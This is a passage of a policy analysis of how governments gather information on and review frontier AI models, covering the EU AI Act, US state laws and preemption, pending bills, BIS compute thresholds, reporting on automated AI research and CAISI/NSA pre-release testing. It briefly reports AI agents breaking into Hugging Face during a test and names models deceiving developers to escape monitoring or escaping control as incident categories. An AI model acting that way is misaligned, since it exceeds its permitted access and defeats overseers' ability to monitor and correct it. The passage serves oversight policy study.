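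Much of his evidence concerns OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Conner concludes that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and acted accordingly.

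A licence is ordinarily permission that a company must get before it acts, with a penalty for going ahead without it. The GPT-5.6 launch looks a lot like this from the outside, but OpenAI agreed to the request, so nobody knows whether refusing would have brought a penalty. In the Anthropic case, according to HSF Kramer, the company had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. If so, cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which complicates Conner's account of the administration punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. Failing to protect companies that cooperate is arguably worse for a voluntary system than punishing those that refuse, because a developer could hand over its model for review and still lose the right to sell it.

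The evidence supports a narrower version of the charge. In the summer of 2026 the government controlled the timing of at least one major release by request, soon after it had used compulsion in another case. It is hard to say whether it has done so regularly since, because the framework remains unpublished. Publishing it would be the simplest way for the administration to answer its critics. Hashim and colleagues share Conner's reading to some extent, describing a new Senate bill that would require licences as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

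The two sides disagree less about the underlying power than the word "licensing" suggests. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. It worries about favouritism, arguing that under secret rules a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

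### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit powers to request information about general-purpose AI models, test them and restrict them. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

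If the provider's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models), for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider must then give access to the model, which can include the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

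Providers that refuse, or that send incorrect or misleading answers, face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with the $10,000 fine in section 705. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information the same month.

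The Commission may use these articles only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and the AI Act leaves national security to the member states. It is also slower than the Commerce Department was in June, because it has to define its questions and wait for answers. But a provider knows in advance what the Commission may demand and can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

### State laws and the attempt to displace them

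American states can pass laws to protect their residents under their own general authority, without a grant of power from Congress. California, New York and Illinois have used that authority to impose duties on frontier developers. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the state's law, SB 53. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

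Each law applies only to companies with some connection to the state. In practice this isn't much of a limit, because several leading developers have their headquarters in California and the rest want customers there. A state law also isn't invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of the affected farmers were in other states.

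Congress can override state laws, however, and lawyers call this preemption. The administration and much of the industry have wanted it since 2025, and their attempts have become steadily more modest:

- July 2025: the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous.
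- March 2026: the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- June 2026: a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years.
- July 2026: the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas, namely risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
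- November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, proposed to let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal one.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote, the March request and Trahan's change. Broadband Breakfast also reported that 203 state lawmakers in 42 states signed a letter opposing the June draft's three-year freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

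The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, supports the industry's complaint about conflicting state requirements with an estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate is therefore little help in judging what it costs a frontier developer to file reports in three states.

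For gathering information, the argument for keeping the state laws is stronger. They are the only American statutes in force that were written to make frontier developers report on safety. If Congress displaced them without an equivalent, officials would lose a source of mandatory reports.

The administration has also tried to displace state laws without Congress. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to do this. An executive order can send federal lawyers to court, but judges still have to find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency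 Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had settled the question. Colorado may have had other reasons, but the case suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without a ruling.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the federal government a power designed for requesting information on frontier AI risks. None of them is law, and one is only a discussion draft.

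The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers by size. A large developer is one that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies, would assess whether these companies keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The bill defines "acceptable" as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves the assessor much room for judgement.

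In some respects, the July text is closer to the state laws than the June draft was. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, noted that the June draft's list of critical safety incidents left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The July bill includes them. However, it lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods later let a company train a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

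The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the bill, says the bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

Trahan's revision and two new proposals followed in late 2026. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues on 4 December, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of the new proposals, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, proposed the other, the SAFE AI Act.

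| Proposal | What developers would have to provide | Who would examine models or developers | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Outside auditors and licensed private organisations | Government can suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Much the same, with wider incident reporting | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
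| MONITOR Act | Whatever approval requires | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Safety frameworks, incident reports, access for government evaluators | Government staff working inside companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |

MONITOR has the simplest way of getting answers, because a developer that withheld them would not get its licence. The SAFE AI Act would let officials see the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, so they could examine models that are never sold. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release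 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved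 an unreleased model.

Any of these bills would need support from both parties. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. That is fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest proposals with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later. Even if it became law in January 2027, the evaluators would probably not arrive until mid-2028.

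## Choosing who reports and what they are asked

Whichever bill Congress passes, someone will have to write the reporting form and decide who reports, when, on what subjects, and how officials follow up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already made these decisions in a detailed quarterly reporting rule that it proposed in September 2024, though the rule never took effect.

### The 2024 proposal

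On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. Its later press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes this survey as a pilot.

A survey of that kind reaches only the companies that officials already know about. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to come forward themselves. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A university could have counted as a company. A Chinese developer training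 its models in China would not have had to report to BIS.

Either of two activities triggered the duty:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second.

The reporting duty also covered plans for the next six months. Because one threshold was for computing clusters, the duty applied to cloud companies that own the hardware but may not train large models themselves. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, with a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

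The reporting cycle had four steps:

1. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January, the company sent BIS an email listing its activities and its plans for the following six months.
2. BIS replied with detailed questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days to send a fuller version, and another 14 if that was incomplete too.
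4. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company had seven days, or longer if it asked for an extension.

Under this schedule, a company that decided quickly could have finished a training run before BIS heard of it. Suppose a company decided on 20 July to begin a sixty-day run on 1 August. It would have just missed the July reporting date, so BIS would have heard of the run on 15 October, two weeks after it ended. Detailed answers would not have been due until mid-November at the earliest, and BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions. Such cases would probably have been rare, because companies have to secure the chips for runs of this size and so normally plan them well ahead. Requiring companies to notify BIS before starting a run would have prevented these cases.

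Splitting the notice from the questions was a sensible choice. The notice stayed simple enough for a company to know whether it had to file one, and BIS could change the questions as models changed without writing a new rule. The questions had to cover at least these topics:

- current and planned work on training the models, and how the company protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who held the model weights, and how the company protected them
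- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them
- anything else that bore on the models' safety and reliability, or on national security.

For the red-team results, BIS named the abilities that worried it: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, using software to influence events, and self-replicating.

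A company with nothing new could send a short affirmation instead. It had to do so for seven quarters in a row after its last reported activity, and then it could stop. The notice described this affirmation in two different ways, which a final rule would have had to reconcile. Under the introduction's wording, the company would affirm that nothing had changed since its last report, but under the draft regulation's, it would affirm only that it had no activity above the thresholds. If a company finished training in March and discovered in May that someone had stolen the weights, it would have had a change to report in July under the introduction's wording. Under the regulation's wording, it could arguably have sent the affirmation, because it was neither training a model nor acquiring a cluster.

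The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments until 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order three months later. By February 2026 BIS had still issued no final rule. In a May 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Trump to make developers report under the same part of the Defense Production Act, but only on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

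### Counting operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. BIS also counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

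Take a model with 500 billion parameters. Training it on 30 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just below BIS's line. Training it on 40 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. The line falls at about 33 trillion tokens. The two models would probably have similar abilities, but only the larger run would trigger a report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so even the smaller run exceeds the European line nine times over.

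Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is a fifth of what the 500-billion-parameter model needs, even though this model is four times as large.

Who has to report also depends on how a rule defines a training run. BIS included fine-tuning, the further training that a model receives after its main run, but its draft regulation applied the threshold to "any AI model training run". A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 4 × 10^25 for a later one could have argued that neither exceeded the threshold. SB 53 requires developers to add the two together. The AI Act also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data.

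A cluster at BIS's reporting threshold, 10^20 operations a second, could complete a reportable training run in about a month. In practice, a large cluster might achieve 40% of its theoretical speed, which here would be 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate it would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, and its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

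If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a reportable cluster needs 100,000 chips. But many AI chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and BIS did not specify the precision. On a strict reading, 50,000 chips might have been enough, so a company could be unsure whether it had to report.

### Revenue and spending

Governments can also use a company's finances to decide who reports. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue. A developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties under the law, but it must send quarterly summaries only if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

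In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed covering developers that had spent at least $100 million on computation for training frontier models in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. It argued that a model's abilities increasingly come from more than its training, so a threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. By August, the group had dropped the revenue test. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) covers only companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

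Five invented companies show how much the choice matters.

| Invented company | BIS, 2024 | SB 53 quarterly summaries | ARI, May 2026 | ARI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion spent on training, $10 billion revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no product yet: 2 × 10^26, $400 million, $20 million | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient developer: 4 × 10^25, $60 million, $300 million | No | No | No | No |
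| Maker of a popular chatbot: 6 × 10^25, $80 million, $900 million | No | No | Probably | No |
| Cloud company with a 2 × 10^20 cluster that trains nothing | Yes | No | No | No |

The start-up is the most worrying case for California. It may have one of the world's most capable models, but it sends no quarterly summaries because its money comes from investors. The answer for the chatbot maker in the fourth column is uncertain because the letter did not define a frontier model. The efficient developer and the chatbot maker would both exceed the EU's threshold if they sold their models in Europe.

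Accounts are practical to use because companies already keep them, auditors check them, and officials can read them without understanding how a model works. The May proposal also combined affiliates, so that a company could not avoid reporting by splitting itself up. But a developer that makes its own chips or owns its data centres has no rental bill and has to decide what its computation cost, so two companies could do the same training run and report quite different spending.

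The price of computation also changes. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, so nearly any company that crosses ARI's compute line also crosses its spending line. If the price falls by a third, the run costs about $93 million. A company that did one such run a year and little else would then fall outside the August version, even though its model was just as capable. A spending line therefore needs regular review, for much the same reason as a compute line.

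### Capability

BIS based its reporting trigger on training compute, even though officials mainly care about what a model can do. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly by whether they performed well at dangerous tasks, or could easily be changed to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards. But companies can't test a model before it exists, so under a rule based only on capability, BIS could not have learned about planned training runs. Companies do know in advance how much compute a run will use. A capability rule would also have given them a reason to test less thoroughly, since they would not have had to report a model that scored poorly.

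The June 2026 order uses a classified capability benchmark to decide which models need review, so a developer may not know the threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but argues that the government should publish its thresholds, as it has for other dual-use technology. Export rules gave public thresholds for encryption key length and computer hardware performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public compute or capability threshold so that developers know whether they face review, while the tests stay classified.

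Her approach deals with most of the uncertainty, but a public capability limit has a drawback that the encryption limits did not. Anyone can count the bits in a key, but a model's score depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that knew the exact test could stop trying while its model's score was just below the limit. A public compute limit combined with a secret capability test would be harder to game than if both were public.

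The EU already combines a compute threshold with case-by-case judgment. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Officials can therefore add models that the threshold misses and exempt those it wrongly includes, provided that they have staff who can judge a model's abilities.

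### What the thresholds miss

More efficient training makes a fixed compute threshold less useful every year. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves annually. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 6 × 10^25 next year and 1.5 × 10^25 in three years. All three versions would be equally dangerous, but only the first would cross the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capability. A drawback of lowering the threshold is that it also catches companies that use a lot of computation inefficiently and end up with unremarkable models.

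Computation used after training is harder to cover with a threshold. A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer, tries again after failing, or uses software tools. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-billion-parameter model uses about 10^18 operations to write a million tokens. Ten thousand attempts of that length take about 10^22 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. None of this adds to the training total, so a developer could greatly improve what its model achieves without getting closer to the threshold.

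ARI argued in its letter that dollar thresholds cover these improvements better, which is only partly true. Its $100 million test counted money spent on training, not the cost of running the model. The revenue test might have caught a company whose model had become more useful in this way, but only once customers paid for it.

Thresholds and duties that depend on sales or public release don't cover a model that stays inside the company. BIS would have learned of such a model because reporting under its rule began with training plans. ARI's August plan counts internal use as deployment, and notes evidence that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before the public can use them. The EU's rules are weaker here because most of a provider's duties depend on its placing a model on the EU market, and a model used only for a company's own research may never be placed there.

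No single threshold is enough, but compute seems the best way to decide which companies must make an initial report, because a company can calculate it before training and cannot avoid reporting by keeping the model private. Compute is a poor guide to how worried officials should be about a model. Test results are better, and BIS's second round of questions was the natural place to ask for them.

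### The questions California and the EU now ask

SB 53 is the main American law in force that requires scheduled reports on frontier models. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a real prospect that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

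Covering internal use is a good choice because other reporting duties tend to miss it. But the developer decides how to assess the risk and how much of the assessment to summarise, and it may choose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months. Two companies could therefore send summaries that officials could not compare. One might describe the risk as low because its model had failed a difficult test, and the other because nobody had yet seen its model do harm.

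The EU asks for more detail. Providers can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code involves two main kinds of document about the models themselves.

The model documentation includes the model's design, its number of parameters, where its training data came from, how long training took and how much energy it used. Providers give training compute as a number of operations to two significant figures, so an official can compare it with the 10^25 threshold. Providers keep this documentation up to date but send it to the AI Office only when asked.

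A provider submits the safety and security report only for models with systemic risk, normally before placing them on the market. The provider explains what risks it looked for, how it tested for them, what safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which help an official see whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused to try. For its most capable models, a provider generally updates the report at least every six months.

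Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. This notice covers some of what BIS's quarterly notice would have covered, though BIS would also have asked about data centres. Officials would learn the most about a particular model from the European documents, while BIS's reports would have been the best source on the industry and its plans. California's summaries come closest to a regular account of how companies use their own models internally, but the law largely lets developers decide what to include.

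### AI that builds AI

In October 2026, ARI proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that reports are out of date before officials finish reading them. Some people in the industry share this concern. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this kind of research, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

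California is moving in the same direction. Random Lengths News reported that the November recommendations would let the state limit recursive self-improvement and would require transparency about its dangers. The article describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. That definition is a poor basis for a reporting question, because a company could truthfully answer no as long as one person still approved the final design. The answer would change to yes only when that approval ended, which is when a warning would be least useful.

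In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises a related problem with proposals to pause or ban such work. He distinguishes AI that makes a limited improvement from AI that improves the process of making further improvements, and asks which everyday practices would count. A programmer might use a coding agent to speed up training, and another agent might run the experiments and select the best results. Lorica says he is wary of new regulation, but the difficulty he describes is real and would affect supporters of a ban at least as much as opponents.

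A reporting duty can avoid much of it by asking for an amount. Under ARI's August plan, developers would report every quarter on the automation of their research in four broad categories of work, mainly with figures that an outsider could check. These figures include the share of computation that goes to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that people examine. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to say so within four business days.

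Suppose agents working on their own use 20% of a company's research computation in one quarter, and people examine 40% of the agents' work. In the next quarter, the agents use 35% and people examine 15%. If the examined work is typical of the rest, the share of research computation that produces unexamined work has risen from 12% to about 30%. An official can see from these figures that human oversight is shrinking quickly and ask why, although the figures don't show whether the company has achieved recursive self-improvement.

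The figures could still mislead. An agent that improves software used in every experiment may need very little computation, so the figures would barely reflect its importance. Carefully examining 5% of the output may also be worth more than glancing at all of it. ARI tries to address the second problem with a test of meaningful oversight. A company would report, for example, whether people can intervene before the AI's work goes into further research, and whether the amount and speed of that work leave them time to judge it.

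The scheme copies the quarterly and urgent reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Decades of court decisions help those companies judge which changes need an urgent report. AI developers would have no such decisions to guide them, so a fixed threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of autonomous work, would be easier to follow.

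ARI's strongest argument for starting soon is that people disagree about whether automated research will accelerate or stall. The companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. Early reports will be the only baseline for measuring an acceleration, and if progress stalls instead, officials will have spent some time on uninteresting reports. To encourage candour, the plan keeps most of the information confidential, punishes knowingly false statements, and protects companies from being penalised solely for a truthful disclosure.

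### Writing questions that companies can answer

BIS's topics covered reasonable concerns, but several would have produced answers that were hard to use. For example, asking about "relevant" red-team testing let a company choose the tests on which its model looked safest. A useful answer needs a defined quantity, a date, a statement of how uncertain the result is and, if the question is about a model's ability, a named test. The questions on the right are illustrations and do not come from any existing form.

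| Too vague | Answerable |
|---|---|
| How large is the model you are training? | How many operations had the run used by 15 October, and what total do you expect, to two significant figures? |
| Are the weights secure? | On 15 October, how many people and automated agents were able to copy the full weights? When did an outside team last try to steal them, and did it succeed? |
| Can the model carry out cyberattacks? | How many of the tasks in a named test did the model complete, on what date, with how many attempts at each task and with which safeguards switched off? |
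| Does AI do your research? | In the past quarter, what share of research computation did agents use without a person approving each experiment? |

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's reported success rate. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is about 65%. A company could truthfully report either figure. Asking for both the number of attempts and the tools the model used also captures some of the computation spent after training, which the report would otherwise leave out.

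Uncertainty matters most when officials look for a trend. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 tasks (30%) in one quarter, and its successor completes 16 (40%). With so few tasks, plausible success rates run from about 18% to 45% for the earlier model and from 26% to 55% for the later one, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, the ranges would be about 26% to 35% and 35% to 45%, and officials could be fairly confident that the newer model was better. These ranges account only for chance in the choice of tasks. The company should separately explain whether it thinks more effort in testing would have produced a higher score.

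A form made up entirely of such questions would miss a danger that nobody had yet designed a test for. BIS's last topic, other information about safety or national security, was vague, but it was the only place where a company could have reported something officials had not thought to ask about. It would work better as a narrower, time-limited question: what did the company's own staff learn about the model in the past three months that surprised them?

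## Testing models before release

A government that tests a model itself can decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and when to stop testing, all of which the developer decides when it reports its own results. Government testers can also see for themselves what the model does, and can give every company's model the same test so that the results are comparable. They still depend on the developer for access and often for technical help, so they are less independent than a food inspector who buys a sample from a shop.

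Officials also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know which control software a foreign hacking group is trying to break into, or that a terrorist group has failed at a particular step in making a pathogen. Testers with that knowledge can check whether a model provides the help the group lacks. A company's biologists might see only a correct, ordinary answer about laboratory technique, and the government can't easily tell them what to look for without revealing what it knows.

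Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that private testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is convincing for weapons and espionage, but weaker for questions such as whether a model can break into an ordinary company's network, because most of the relevant knowledge is public.

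### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for testing models before release and for joint research on AI security.

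CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If they all came after the 2024 agreements, that is about two a month. Edwards (2026) adds in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers have given CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

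Testers need models without safeguards because a public model will normally refuse a request to attack a network. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. Anyone who bypasses the safeguard or steals the weights can use whatever ability the model has. Testers also need the version that the public will use, to find out how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Anthropic's Fable, the safeguarded version of Mythos, needed both tests.

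White House officials soon told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they finished the executive order on AI security, Hindustan Times reported. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

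Executive Order 14409 gave the security agencies the leading role in deciding which models need review. The Federation of American Scientists calls the result the first federal review framework for frontier models. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

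Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

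The text on the White House website makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, with no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The order also doesn't specify how to count the days if a developer skips the partners and releases its model directly to the public.

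The order does not name the body that examines a model once the NSA has declared it covered. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the framework. The order never mentions CAISI, and only requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, Hindustan Times reported. There is a reasonable case for putting the NSA in charge of measuring hacking ability, since its staff break into foreign networks, but CAISI already had agreements with the developers and experience testing their models.

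The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This exclusion may matter little for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to improve in many fields at once, but it matters more for specialised biological models, for which BIS had planned a much lower reporting threshold in 2024.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also does not require developers to submit their models, set a deadline for officials to finish a review, or specify what should happen if testers find something alarming.

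### Reviews since August

The administration has not published the framework it finished in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of reviews or say whether a company had taken part. Outsiders therefore rely largely on what companies choose to tell them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the review led OpenAI to change anything.

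The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the AI testing framework. Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

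Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. UK AISI needs access to American companies' models. If the framework prevented or delayed that access, the public could lose its best source of government test results.

Governments have reason to keep test tasks classified and to withhold findings that might help an attacker, but those reasons don't apply to the basic procedure, such as who conducts a review and what happens after a bad result.

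The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would put some of the procedure into law. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also give the agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats.

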